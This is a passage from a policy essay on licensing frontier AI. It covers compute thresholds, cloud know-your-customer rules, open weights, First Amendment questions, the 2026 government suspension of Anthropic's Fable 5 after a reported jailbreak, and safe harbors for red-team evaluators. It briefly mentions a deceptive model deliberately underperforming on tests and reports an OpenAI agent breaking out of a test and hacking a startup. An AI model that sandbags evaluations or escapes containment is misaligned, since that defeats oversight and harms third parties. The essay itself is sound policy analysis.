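Capability tests come closest to measuring what a licensing authority wants to know, but passing them doesn't prove that a model is safe. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 5% of attempts. Testers who try ten times have about a 60% chance of seeing no success, while an attacker who tries a hundred times is more than 99% likely to succeed at least once. Small changes in a prompt's wording can also alter a model's answers, and Heim and Koessler warn that a deceptive model might deliberately underperform.

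Counting users would suit a law about biased hiring tools, because a biased model does more damage when more employers use it. The count is little help with Northmoor's pathogen problem, where one user could be enough to cause the harm. Bommasani and colleagues note that it also works badly for open weights, because the developer may not know who has downloaded and adapted the model.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the law to companies that spend more than a set amount each year on AI research or on computing power. This rule would have covered o1-mini because OpenAI made it, without officials having to decide which parts of its training to count. It could also cover dangers that arise before any model goes on sale, such as the theft of research secrets or sabotage by an employee. Ball and Ramakrishnan left open how strict the duties should be, so the spending threshold could trigger either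 a licence requirement or a mild reporting rule.

Bommasani and colleagues seem to disagree, since they generally advise against thresholds based on a developer's size, but they mainly object to ordinary measures such as the number of employees. Such measures might exclude Anthropic or OpenAI, whose workforces are small by some standards, and include a huge manufacturer that is only experimenting with AI. A threshold based on AI spending avoids both mistakes, but it doesn't solve the problem they illustrate with DeepSeek, that a fairly small developer can produce an influential and possibly risky model. As training becomes cheaper, a spending test will miss more such developers.

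Lawmakers can combine a compute threshold with other tests and require developers to meet all of them or any one. SB 53, the frontier law California adopted in 2025, reserves its heaviest duties for developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. This protects startups, but it also exempts any developer that meets only one of the two tests. The AI Act is closer to the second approach, because the European Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP after considering its capabilities, its users and other evidence. The Commission can therefore cover an efficient model that the threshold misses, but some developers can't be sure whether the rules will apply to them.

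LawAI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* observes that courts and regulators might use training compute as a guide to risk even where the law sets no formal threshold. Officials might also give developers no guide at all. The advocacy group ARI (2026) wrote in August that the Trump administration was regularly preventing the release of frontier models "based on unspecified criteria". If that is accurate, a developer in Northmoor's position could not know before training whether officials would block its model. With even a crude threshold, it would at least know to expect scrutiny.

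## What enforcement would mean for published models, privacy and speech

Because developers could try to avoid scrutiny, officials enforcing a licence would have to find large training runs, identify the customers behind them, inspect what they were training, stop the release of unlicensed weights and punish people who evaded the rules. Open-weights advocates and civil libertarians object mostly to the later steps, which require far more power over private citizens than the earlier ones.

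### What officials would have to see

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, worked out a plan for the first two steps. Like Microsoft, they wanted companies that rent out computing power to check who their customers are. Most AI developers find it impractical to build their own data centres, so they rent chips from cloud companies. In 2023 American cloud companies did not have to verify customers' identities before giving them access to advanced AI chips.

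Finding a large run is the least intrusive step, since a cloud company can work out a customer's total computing use from its bill. If each chip sustained 10^15 operations a second, the imaginary Northmoor would be billed for about 56 million chip-hours for its run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP. But if Northmoor divided the work equally among three cloud companies, each would see only 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP, below a threshold of 10^26. Egan and Heim therefore want the companies to cooperate, with government guidance on how to share information without breaking antitrust law. In practice, someone would need to keep a combined record of who was buying a lot of computing power.

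A developer that owns its data centre has no supplier to report it. Egan and Heim suggest that these developers could keep the same records about themselves, but leave the details to further research. Microsoft's proposal to license the data centres would also have covered these developers.

Above the threshold, a cloud company would verify each customer's identity, keep records, look for fraud and report anyone who matched a "high-risk" profile set by the government. The government could also tell the company to refuse service. Egan and Heim consider this gentler than restricting chip sales, because a cloud company can cut off a customer at any time, while nobody can take back an exported chip. They also argue that the scheme can work without sacrificing privacy, since cloud companies already know how much computing each customer uses.

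They are right about the amount of computing, but a report to the government threatens privacy much more than a bill in a company's accounts does. A customer that loses access because it fits an official profile may also never learn why. These problems are small while the threshold is so high that only a few dozen companies ever reach it, but they grow if officials lower it.

Inspection goes further than collecting a name and a bill, which don't show whether Northmoor is training a language model or simulating the weather. Northmoor's worrying test result in August exists only in its own files. An inspector would need a right to see those files, and perhaps the model and its training data, which could include trade secrets and personal information. Egan and Heim's scheme can work without inspection, but a licence that depends on test results needs it unless the authority is willing to trust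 the developer's own report of them.

Officials could forbid publication by ordering Northmoor not to upload its weights and the main hosting sites not to accept them. That would probably work until a copy leaked. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes and fits on a cheap memory stick, while Llama 3.1 405B takes up about 810 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive. To stop people from sharing such files, the state would have to monitor private transfers or search computers. None of the main proposals of 2023 included such measures, but the leak of Meta's first LLaMA model suggests that a licensing authority would have to deal with leaked copies early on.

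Punishment works best against companies with money and offices in the country, and does little against an anonymous uploader or a foreign laboratory. In July 2026, after an OpenAI agent broke out of a test and hacked a technology startup, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced an "AI Kill Switch Act". DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) describes the bill as part of a push for a government off switch. Officials could use such a switch on a model in a known data centre, but not on copies they can't locate.

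### Falling costs

Narayanan and Kapoor think enforcement is bound to fail. In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, they point out that malicious developers can ignore a licence requirement, so governments would have to monitor data centres. Monitoring works only while a dangerous model needs an unusually large amount of computing power. As training gets cheaper, officials would have to monitor smaller and smaller customers, and persuade other countries to do the same. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that licensing could at most "buy a few years of time".

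Their main example is Falcon, one of the most capable open models of mid-2023. Its developers trained it on 384 Nvidia A100 chips for 60 days, and Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that this would cost less than $1 million. The calculation is easy to check:

384 chips × 60 days × 24 hours = 552,960 chip-hours

They quote prices of $1.44 to $4.10 an hour, so the run would cost about $0.8 million to $2.3 million. It would cost less than $1 million only if the developer paid less than $1.81 an hour. That is possible, because bulk buyers usually get a discount, but the estimate is at the optimistic end of their own range and leaves out salaries, data and failed experiments.

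A bigger problem is that Falcon would not have needed a licence under a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Even if all 384 chips had run at their rated speed for the full 60 days, they would have performed about 6 × 10^23 operations, less than 1% of the threshold. Falcon shows that many people could afford to train a good model in 2023, but not that they could afford to train a frontier model. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a rule limited to the most powerful models might be more feasible.

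Their argument about the trend is stronger. They note that the compute needed to train an image classifier to a given standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 15 months. Ho and colleagues estimate an even faster decline for language models. At the rates assumed earlier, a capability that costs $70 million today would cost about $1 million in three years, so "a few years" seems about right.

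Supporters of licensing can accept this and still think the delay is worthwhile. In three years a government could stockpile vaccines or repair the software that hospitals depend on. But the monitoring might well last longer than the benefit. Once officials had the power to track large customers, they could keep a dangerous capability under control only by tracking smaller ones too, so they would always have a reason to expand the monitoring.

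Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, noticed that people who call licensing unenforceable often also say it would stifle competition. He replied that the two claims can hardly both be true, because a rule that everyone evades doesn't stifle anyone. He allowed for an exception, where licensing hinders some developers but not enough of them to prevent the danger.

That exception could easily be the norm. Suppose 100 developers can train a certain kind of model, and ten of them are willing to break the law. If a licence requirement leads 60 of the 90 law-abiding developers to give up, 40 developers remain, including all ten lawbreakers. Competition is much weaker, and the lawbreakers' share of developers has risen from 10% to 25%. Licensing would still have reduced the risks of theft and of honest mistakes.

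The complaints that a licence is easy to evade and that it burdens honest startups apply most strongly at different times. When a model needs tens of thousands of chips, few people can train it in secret, so a licence is relatively easy to enforce. A few years later, evading the rule costs little, but an honest startup still has to pay for the licence. Critics who make both complaints about the same model in the same year need to explain who is evading the rule and who is obeying it.

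### Why licences fit open weights badly

Microsoft and others wanted developers to monitor their models after release and authorities to be able to withdraw a licence. Neither measure achieves much once the weights are public, because the developer doesn't know who is using the model and can't fix or recall the copies. Anyone with modest skills can also train away the safeguards. An authority would therefore have to decide once, before publication, whether to accept every later use of the model.

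Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, thought no developer could meet such a standard. In his July 2023 essay *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, he compared a model to a computer or a pen, which people can use for almost anything. Nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose tool will never do harm, so requiring proof of safety before release would in effect forbid release. Large companies and governments would keep the full models for themselves, and everyone else would get restricted products. Howard feared this imbalance of power would be more dangerous than wide access and preferred to regulate harmful uses.

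His comparison supports a weaker conclusion than he wanted. Regulators approve drugs that kill some patients because they weigh the harm against the benefit, and an AI authority could do the same. The risk from a particular model depends on how much it adds to people's ability to do things like make a biological weapon. People can misuse a pen, but it adds almost nothing to that ability.

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues propose a method for assessing this marginal risk against a baseline of existing tools and information. The first steps are to describe the threat, how serious it already is without open models, and how well existing defences work against it. The next are to look for evidence of what the open model adds, consider how hard it would be to defend against the addition, and state the assumptions made. They applied these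 steps to earlier studies of misuse and found that most had not measured the added risk. A study might show, for example, that a model could explain something dangerous, but not check whether a search engine would explain it just as well.

To test Northmoor's model this way, researchers could give it to one group of volunteers and give another group only a search engine and existing models. Both groups would attempt a harmless version of the pathogen work. If they did equally well, officials would have little reason to block the release. The method is compatible with licensing, since a licensing authority could adopt marginal risk as its own test. The authority just couldn't refuse a licence solely because a model can do something frightening.

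One weakness of the method is that the baseline changes with every release. If each of ten successive models raises the chance of a successful attack by 10%, none looks much more dangerous than the last, but together they multiply the chance by about 2.6. A careful regulator would also need to compare each model with a fixed starting point.

Good evidence of harm often emerges only after release, when nobody can recall published weights. A mistaken approval is therefore much harder to correct than a mistaken delay, so it is reasonable to ask for stronger evidence of safety before Northmoor publishes its weights than before it opens a website. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues themselves list the inability to withdraw access as a distinctive feature of open models.

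How much a delay achieves depends on how soon someone else publishes a similar model. The Business Times reported that Chinese open models rivalled American ones by July 2026, but this was a journalist's judgement of general quality. It didn't measure dangerous abilities, which can lag behind or run ahead of general quality. If open models are now only months behind, blocking Northmoor's release would delay public access to a similar model by only months unless China did the same. A small gap also means that people can soon use nearly the best available models with no one watching, which supporters of licensing most want to prevent.

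### Prior restraint

Civil libertarians are concerned that a licence to publish model weights resembles a prior restraint, because the weights stay private until an official agrees to their release. A prior restraint is an official order that forbids publication, as opposed to a penalty afterwards, and American courts are deeply suspicious of such orders.

The most important precedent involves encryption. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish Snuffle, an encryption program he had written. The State Department classed it as a munition and told him he would need an export licence for the source code, his paper about it and the instructions. He wrote repeatedly to the department but could not find out exactly what the rules covered. In *Bernstein v. Department of State*, a federal district court decided that source code is speech and that the licensing rules were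 an unconstitutional prior restraint.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which fought those export controls, argues that people need access to good software to express themselves freely, and that efforts to restrict AI models raise the same constitutional concerns as the old limits on encryption. In a later case about technical files, EFF also objected to the procedure, because the publisher could not challenge the State Department's decision in court and the government did not have to prove that a restraint was necessary.

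A licence could also give officials influence over what models say. If an authority could refuse any model that failed its tests, it could start with questions about pathogens and later add questions about elections, and developers would train their models to give the approved answers. AI ethics researchers would face an awkward choice, because a test for prejudice comes closer to judging opinions than a test for help with a virus does. Welfare claimants might welcome such a test, but a different government could use the same power to decide that a model was prejudiced against its supporters.

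EFF does not oppose all regulation. It criticised the Trump administration for cutting back rules against serious AI threats, and accepts that the cybersecurity risks of advanced AI may eventually justify limited rules. CDT wanted rules for how organisations deploy AI, as its 2024 letter with Mozilla showed. Both groups mainly want to keep the state from controlling publication and private communication.

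Free-market libertarians give more weight to business. In *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*, written for the Cato Institute, Frazier (2026) worries that arbitrary decisions will discourage innovation and entrepreneurship, but he does want Congress to pass a framework for governing AI. A ban on discriminatory hiring software would probably appeal more to CDT than to Cato, even though both might oppose requiring a licence to publish a model.

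### Would the First Amendment forbid a licence?

The answer is probably no, according to Mark and Scher's legal analysis in *Governing AI R&D* (2025). They favour approval rules, and Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligent AI. They still take the constitutional objections seriously.

*Bernstein* may give less protection than its admirers suppose. The appeals court in the case distinguished source code, which programmers read and discuss, from object code, which only machines read, and declined to treat object code as speech. Its decision is not binding precedent. By this reasoning, the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms but not weights, since nobody can read billions of parameters as a message.

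The claim about weights is the weaker part of this argument. A digital recording is also a list of numbers that only a machine can read, yet the Constitution clearly protects the song. Weights differ from a recording in that they contain no particular message. But Mark and Scher also think the text people write with a model is probably protected as their own speech, and a court might hesitate to let the state ban the tool they use to write it.

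They also argue that even if the First Amendment covers models, courts accept licensing systems with four safeguards: the law sets clear standards, officials decide promptly, applicants can go to court, and the government has to justify a refusal. EFF found nearly the same protections missing from the State Department's rules. If a court decided that a licence had nothing to do with the content of speech, even these safeguards might be unnecessary.

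Tests for help with biological weapons would be harder to defend on that basis, since they examine what a model says about a particular topic. A court might then apply strict scrutiny, which requires a rule to be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. Few rules survive it, but in 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on supporting terrorist groups, even though it prevented a charity from teaching two such groups to resolve conflicts peacefully. The government did not have to show that either group was about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher expect similar reasoning to help defend a rule against releasing models that assist with biological weapons. They are less confident about rules meant to stop AI from escaping human control, because a judge might find that threat too speculative.

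A ban on publishing AI research would face a much higher standard. The government would have to show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. In the government's best-known success, a judge stopped a magazine from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. Officials trying to suppress leaked weights could lose in the same way, even if the courts accepted their arguments.

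The Supreme Court has not ruled on whether software or the output of language models is speech, so this analysis is a forecast. It is good evidence that Congress could write a licensing law that survives in court. It does not support officials who want to act without such a law, because Mark and Scher conclude that an agency would need new powers from Congress. They also doubt that ordinary administrative procedure could keep up with the technology, which would tempt officials to skip it.

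### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos 5 model with extra safeguards for public use, while limiting Mythos 5 itself to a small group. On 12 June, the Trump administration's Commerce Department sent the company a letter. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter ordered it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, including those who work for Anthropic. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, explains that Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality. Within hours, the company had turned off both models for everyone.

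Government power therefore did cause the suspension, but why the government used it is only partly clear. Someone had shown the government a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) identifies the source as Amazon. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the technique made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the demonstration had found only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a jailbreak.

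The two sides also disagree about the hours before the letter. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, an unnamed official accused the company of "recklessness". A source close to Anthropic said officials gave no details in their first call and only asked the company to take Fable down within 90 minutes. Both accounts come from people with a stake in the dispute. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* notes that a further report, that officials feared a China-linked group would reach Mythos through the jailbreak, relies on anonymous sources.

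The order was a kind of licensing requirement. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which lets it require a single company, confidentially and with immediate effect, to get a licence for certain exports. Officials had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but Rozenshtein says this was the first time they had enforced export controls on access to an AI model. Unlike the licences proposed in 2023, this requirement came after the model's release and applied to one developer.

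The order's legal basis is doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a foreigner who sends a prompt and reads the answer has not received the model, since the weights stay on Anthropic's machines. Commerce had earlier treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules, and had said that potential access to a technology doesn't by itself count as a release. The department could answer that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities by training on its outputs. But people can also recover source code from object code, with difficulty, and the rules on releases to foreigners inside the United States still exempt object code. Commerce had also cited a provision about military-intelligence users from countries such as China and Russia, but its order covered foreigners of every nationality. Rozenshtein was more willing to call the legal basis plausible,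 at least for controlling the weights or specific dangerous outputs. A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June.

The dispute ended a week later. Commerce, which had already let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected organisations, lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. The Next Web reports that Anthropic promised in return to look for security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Meanwhile, the White House had asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a few government-approved partners.

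The order did badly against Mark and Scher's four safeguards. Commerce published no standard that Fable had failed, and Anthropic says the letter gave no specific details of the danger, so the company could hardly argue that the government had failed to prove its case. The lawsuit had barely begun when officials changed their minds. Although eighteen days is quick for a government review, it was a long time for customers who depended on the model.

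Frazier complained that nobody could have predicted the order and that officials had not sent similar letters to other companies whose models had similar abilities. EFF made the same comparison and suspected that the government held a grudge against Anthropic. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous killing and domestic spying. The Pentagon had then tried to stop agencies and contractors from doing business with Anthropic, but a court had temporarily blocked it from doing so. EFF left open whether the June order was another punishment or a mistake, and the public evidence doesn't show which it was.

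Opponents of licensing could reasonably treat the episode as a warning against giving officials this kind of discretion. But those officials acted without a licensing law, and a good law might have restrained them. Anthropic itself wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models through "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Rozenshtein and Frazier asked Congress to create a proper framework.

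The jailbreak also shows a limit of approving models before release. Anthropic says the American government, the British AI Security Institute and others helped test Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours before release, yet the government had a demonstration of the jailbreak within three days of it. If that much testing can miss a problem, an authority will sometimes need to withdraw a model it has approved.

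It could do so with Fable because Anthropic held the only copies. If the company had published the weights, the same letter from Commerce would have had no effect, and the export rules make an exception for software that is already widely available. Anyone who had downloaded Fable, whether a startup or someone using it to break into a hospital's computers, could have kept using it on 13 June.

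## Why agreeing to reject a rule does not settle what should replace it

An investor who fears compliance costs and a civil libertarian who objects to prior restraint can both ask Congress to reject a licence for frontier models without agreeing on what it should do instead. Even two critics who share a fear that a few companies will control AI might want opposite remedies. One might want a smaller government, and the other a publicly funded competitor to those companies.

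### Agreeing without a common theory

In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (1994), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein used the term "incompletely theorized agreement" for agreement on an outcome among people who disagree about the reasons for it. In one of his examples, people can support the same law protecting endangered species without deciding whose reason is right. Some think we have obligations to nature itself, others want stable ecosystems, and others hope that an obscure species will yield a medicine.

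Sunstein was mainly interested in judges, who have many cases and little time, and who disagree deeply about principles. They can agree on who wins and on a narrow explanation, and leave their larger theories out of it. This also makes losing easier to accept, because the court hasn't rejected the losers' deepest convictions. But he warned that such an agreement does not guarantee a good outcome. For example, everyone might agree on what a ban on work by people under twenty means, and it would still be a bad rule.

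A vote against a licensing bill would fit this description, since the voters would agree on a particular outcome. The Joint Statement of 2023 fits it less well, because its signatories agreed on a general principle, openness, but not on what it required in particular cases. Sunstein also discusses this reverse situation. People who all condemn murder disagree about abortion, and legislators who cannot agree on details tell an agency to make its rules "feasible" or "reasonable", leaving others to decide what those words mean.

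Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, applied Sunstein's idea of incompletely theorised agreements to AI policy two years before the licensing debate. They suggested that researchers worried about near-term harms and those worried about long-term ones could cooperate on particular policies while keeping their own reasons. They thought this would work best where action was urgent and the underlying dispute was unlikely to end soon. For instance, both groups might want more caution about publishing research that others could misuse, the first to prevent crime and misinformation, the second because it feared the open development of advanced AI. In 2023 several prominent AI ethics researchers instead joined investors in signing a call for more openness, so such agreements can evidently support openness as well as caution.

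Stix and Maas also described how these agreements go wrong. People may settle on a phrase such as "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development" when they needed something like a certification scheme with named safety tests. An agreement can also be brittle. Because nobody has worked out its limits, it may break down at the next question, which for critics of licensing is what to do instead.

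### Blocking and acting

When Congress rejects a bill, the problem that prompted it remains, and the existing law stays in force even if nobody would have chosen it. This differs from a court case, which is usually over once a judge dismisses the claim.

After the German election of July 1932, the Nazis and the Communists together held more than half the seats in parliament. They could vote a chancellor out, but they would never have agreed on a successor. West Germany's 1949 constitution removed that power. Under Article 67, according to the German Bundestag, parliament can vote out a chancellor only by electing a new one. The US Congress has no similar rule for legislation, so its members can defeat a licensing bill without proposing anything else.

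Protest movements can have the same problem. *The Semblance of Democratic Revolution*, a study of Ukraine's 2004 Orange Revolution, attributes the movement's size largely to a "negative coalition" of people with diverse views on policy. Most participants were only weakly committed to the revolution's democratic ideals, and there was no consensus on fundamental policy afterwards. The study suggests that revolutions relying on such quickly assembled coalitions may be inherently unstable.

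The comparison is imperfect because a revolution has to produce a government. Opponents of a licence can disband once they defeat it, because existing law will stay in place. Their coalition is therefore easier to hold together, but they may never find out how much they disagree.

### A worked example

The rankings below are invented, and much tidier than the camps' actual views. Two camps, startup advocates and AI ethics researchers, choose among five options:

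- a licence for frontier models
- no new rules
- disclosure and outside audits for the largest developers
- proof of safety before any high-stakes use of AI
- public computing power and access for researchers

| Choice | Startup advocates | AI ethics researchers |
|---|---|---|
| First | Public computing | Proof of safety |
| Second | No new rules | Disclosure and audits |
| Third | Disclosure and audits | Public computing |
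| Fourth | Licence | No new rules |
| Fifth | Proof of safety | Licence |

The ethics researchers and the startup advocates both prefer any of three alternatives to a licence, namely public computing, disclosure or no new rules, so they could sincerely sign a letter against licensing together. But defeating the licence would leave them with no new rules, and public computing is the only change from there that both camps want. The ethics researchers would also want disclosure, but the startup advocates would oppose it because they prefer no new rules. A reader of the letter might therefore wrongly conclude that the camps agree on all three alternatives.

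If the licence is rejected and nothing else passes, the startup advocates get their second choice and the ethics researchers their fourth. Both are better off than under the licence, so neither was wrong to oppose it. But the startup advocates can now wait, while the ethics researchers still need a new law to get anything they really want.

Now suppose the ethics researchers rank the licence fourth and no new rules last, because they think even a badly aimed regulator is better than none. They can still sign the letter, since they prefer three other options to a licence. But if the licence would otherwise have passed, opposing it means betting that one of those three will follow.

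Whether they should give up the licence for a chance at another law depends on how much they value each result. Suppose they value no new rules at 0, the licence at 20, public computing at 40 and disclosure at 70. If public computing is the only other law that could pass, the bet is worthwhile only if its chance of passing is above 50%. If disclosure is the only other law that could pass, it needs a chance of only about 29%, but the startup advocates would be working against disclosure.

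### Why the status quo usually wins

A common alternative therefore has to be one that every camp prefers to the status quo, not just to licensing. In the example, public computing meets this condition but disclosure does not, however the ethics researchers rank the bottom two options.

The philosopher Gerald Gaus uses a similar test for moral rules in *The Order of Public Reason*. He doubts that people with different values will agree on one best rule, but thinks they can agree on a set of rules that everyone considers better than no rule. This approach is most promising where having no rule would be bad for everyone, as with promises or violence. Some people are fairly content without a new rule for AI, so the set may be very small.

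Even without new rules, the status quo includes civil-rights law, state AI laws and whatever powers the executive branch decides to use. In June 2026, for example, a letter from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to turn off Fable 5. A startup that comes to fear fifty different state laws, or a sudden order against its main supplier, might decide that a federal disclosure law is better than no new rules. Disclosure would then pass the test, even though nobody liked it more than before.

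Political scientists use the idea of veto players to explain why existing rules are hard to change. In *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (2000), George Tsebelis defines veto players as the individual or collective decision-makers who must agree before policy can change. In the United States they are the House, the Senate and the president, although two-thirds majorities in both chambers can override the president. *Veto players in presidential regimes*, which applies the theory, assumes that a proposal will succeed if all veto players prefer it to the status quo. Existing policy is more stable when there are fewer such proposals.

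In a made-up example, rules are rated for strictness from 0 to 10, and existing law is at 2. Each player prefers whichever rule is closer to its own ideal. If the Senate's ideal is 3, it will accept anything between 2 and 4, because those rules are closer to 3 than the existing law is. A president whose ideal is 8 will accept anything above 2. Together they can pass a rule between 2 and 4, much milder than the president wants.

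If the House's ideal is 5, it will accept anything between 2 and 8, so adding it makes no difference. If its ideal is 1, it will accept only rules between 0 and 2, and nothing can pass. So one distant player can block all change, while adding any number of players between the other two would have no effect. Tsebelis uses a two-dimensional version of this reasoning to explain why President Clinton's ambitious health care plan failed in the 1990s, although smaller changes were possible later.

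Tsebelis counts institutions and parties as veto players, so the four camps do not qualify, and neither AI Now nor Andreessen Horowitz has a vote in the Senate. A camp has a veto only if enough legislators, or the president, refuse to act against its wishes. Requiring a bill to be an improvement for every camp is therefore too strict if one camp lacks that support. It can also be too lenient, because a president could veto a bill that all four camps liked.

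### How a replacement can still pass

The test above treats each proposal separately, but politicians often win support for one by pairing it with another. Suppose the startup advocates rate public computing 30 points above the status quo and disclosure 10 points below it. They would rate a bill combining the two 20 points above the status quo, so they would support it even though they would oppose disclosure alone. The ethics researchers would also support the bill, since they prefer both parts to the status quo.

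But the startup advocates would have to trust that the public computing would be provided. A disclosure duty stays in force until someone repeals it, while Congress might have to fund the computing every year. If the advocates thought the chance of funding was less than one in three, the 30 points would be worth less than 10 to them on average, and they would refuse the deal.

Leicht's *A Coalition For The Future* describes a proposed trade of this kind, discussed at a frontier AI conference in Berkeley. AI safety advocates would get federal safety rules for frontier models, and people who wanted faster development would get preemption, meaning that federal law would override many state AI laws. Leicht supported the deal and met few people there who would have rejected it. But he also found deep distrust, with each side wondering whether the other wanted an agreement or was trying to trick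 it.

People who enjoy the same conference are probably easier to reconcile than the groups outside it. A trade between two groups can also hurt a third. If federal preemption overrode state laws against biased hiring software, ethics researchers could lose protections they valued in exchange for safety rules that others wanted.

Preferences can also change. Sunstein thought that leaving theories unsettled lets disagreement turn into consensus as people learn new facts, but Stix and Maas worried that agreeing on one policy too early could cut short a conversation that would have led everyone to prefer another. A quick agreement to oppose licensing could have either effect, depending on whether the critics keep talking afterwards.

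There has been little of that conversation in academic papers. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) examined 3,555 papers on AI safety and AI ethics published up to July 2025, using a language model to rate how far each one engaged with the other field and combined the two fields' ideas. Of the papers that could be rated, the study classed 95.4% as disengaged and only 59 as attempts to bridge the divide while being open about disagreements. Most technical papers have no particular reason to mention the other field, so a disengaged rating doesn't mean that their authors would refuse to cooperate. The study also found shared concerns about transparency and weak governance, which might make disclosure a promising subject for a joint proposal. But it did not cover startup advocates, who are the obstacle to disclosure in the example.

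A new law doesn't need everyone's support. Supporters of licensing could be a third group in the example, ranking the options in this order: licence, disclosure, proof of safety, public computing, no new rules. If each group has a third of the votes, disclosure beats every other option by two to one. After helping to defeat licensing, the ethics researchers could then get their second choice by working with its supporters.

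Tsebelis argues that a parliament has more ways to change the law when its parties can form different majorities. If five parties each have a fifth of the seats, any three can pass a law, but if the same three always govern together, each of them has a veto. In 1987, the Single European Act made new majorities easier to form by letting national governments outvote one another on more matters, and hundreds of new laws followed. Similarly, ethics researchers who treated startup advocates as permanent allies would give them a veto over disclosure. Finding a new majority is harder in the US Senate, though, where 41 of the 100 members can usually block a bill.

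Blocking a bad rule can also be an achievement in itself. In the 1950s and 1960s, as Stix and Maas recount, a group of scientists united to oppose the development of defences against ballistic missiles, and helped prepare the way for a 1972 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union. A treaty limiting missile defences followed directly from their objection, an advantage the critics of licensing lack because rejecting a licence doesn't point to any particular law.

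Critics also have good reason to stop a bad licence early. Once it became law, it would be the status quo, and its supporters would need only one veto player on their side to keep it. Under the original rankings, both camps would want to repeal it but might be unable to.

But a licence that could still pass gives the ethics researchers some leverage. Suppose the startup advocates value no new rules at 0, disclosure at −10 and a licence at −50. If they think the licence has more than a 20% chance of passing, they should accept disclosure to avoid it. Once the licence is defeated, they no longer have that reason to compromise, so ethics researchers who want disclosure should ask for it before they help defeat the licence.

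## What the objectors supported and opposed afterwards

By December 2026, Congress had passed neither a licensing requirement for frontier models nor a substitute for one. Lawmakers and campaigners had put forward many other proposals since 2023, and critics of licensing had supported or opposed several of them. These critics agreed with one another less often than a reader of their joint letters might expect.

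The table gives a camp's position where an organisation or leading figure in that camp has stated one. "In principle" means the organisation made a general statement without naming the measure, and "unclear" doesn't mean neutral.

| Proposal | Open-weights advocates | AI ethics researchers | Startup advocates | Civil libertarians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protection for independent evaluators | Supported (executives at Mozilla and Hugging Face) | Supported (Algorithmic Justice League) | Unclear | Supported for social-media research (Knight First Amendment Institute) |
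| Public computing power | Supported (Mozilla) | Critical of the federal plan (AI Now) | Supported (Andreessen Horowitz) | Unclear |
| State rules for frontier developers, such as SB 53 | Unclear | Unclear | Opposed in principle (Andreessen Horowitz) | Supported in principle (EPIC) |
| Federal disclosure and audits, as in the FRONTIER Act | Unclear | Unclear | Supported brief disclosures in principle (Andreessen Horowitz) | Wanted federal rules to match the strongest state ones (EPIC) |
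| Federal override of state AI laws | Unclear | Opposed the 2025 moratorium (AI Now) | Supported for rules on model development (Andreessen Horowitz) | Opposed (EPIC) |
| A federal charter for every AI company | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

### Protection for outside evaluators

The proposal with the widest support addressed the risks researchers face when they test private models. To find out whether a model is biased or dangerous, they often have to ask it for material its developer forbids. For example, a researcher who suspects that a chatbot treats job applicants differently according to their names might send it 10,000 pairs of applications that differ only in the name. The developer's software might wrongly flag this as abuse and close her account, and the company could threaten to sue if she published her results.

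In March 2024, a group of researchers published an open letter asking AI companies for two promises. *A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming*, by Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, defines a "legal safe harbor" as a promise not to sue people who evaluate a model in good faith and follow established rules for disclosing security flaws. Lawsuits are a realistic threat, because American laws against hacking and breaking copy protection have caused trouble for security researchers before. A "technical safe harbor" is a promise not to close these evaluators' accounts. Researchers need both, because a company that can't sue them could still lock them out.

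According to the accompanying paper, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), the most important condition is that a company shouldn't have sole discretion to decide who acted in good faith, because a company embarrassed by a result has a reason to doubt the motives of the person who found it. Meta and Anthropic both reserved that sole discretion at the time.

The promise about accounts is harder to keep because a criminal probing a model for weaknesses can look just like a researcher. The company has to decide about the account at once, whereas a court can judge good faith afterwards. Longpre and colleagues admit this and suggest that independent experts could review projects in advance or hear appeals against suspensions. Advance review would be a small licensing system, with the usual risk that reviewers approve the wrong person.

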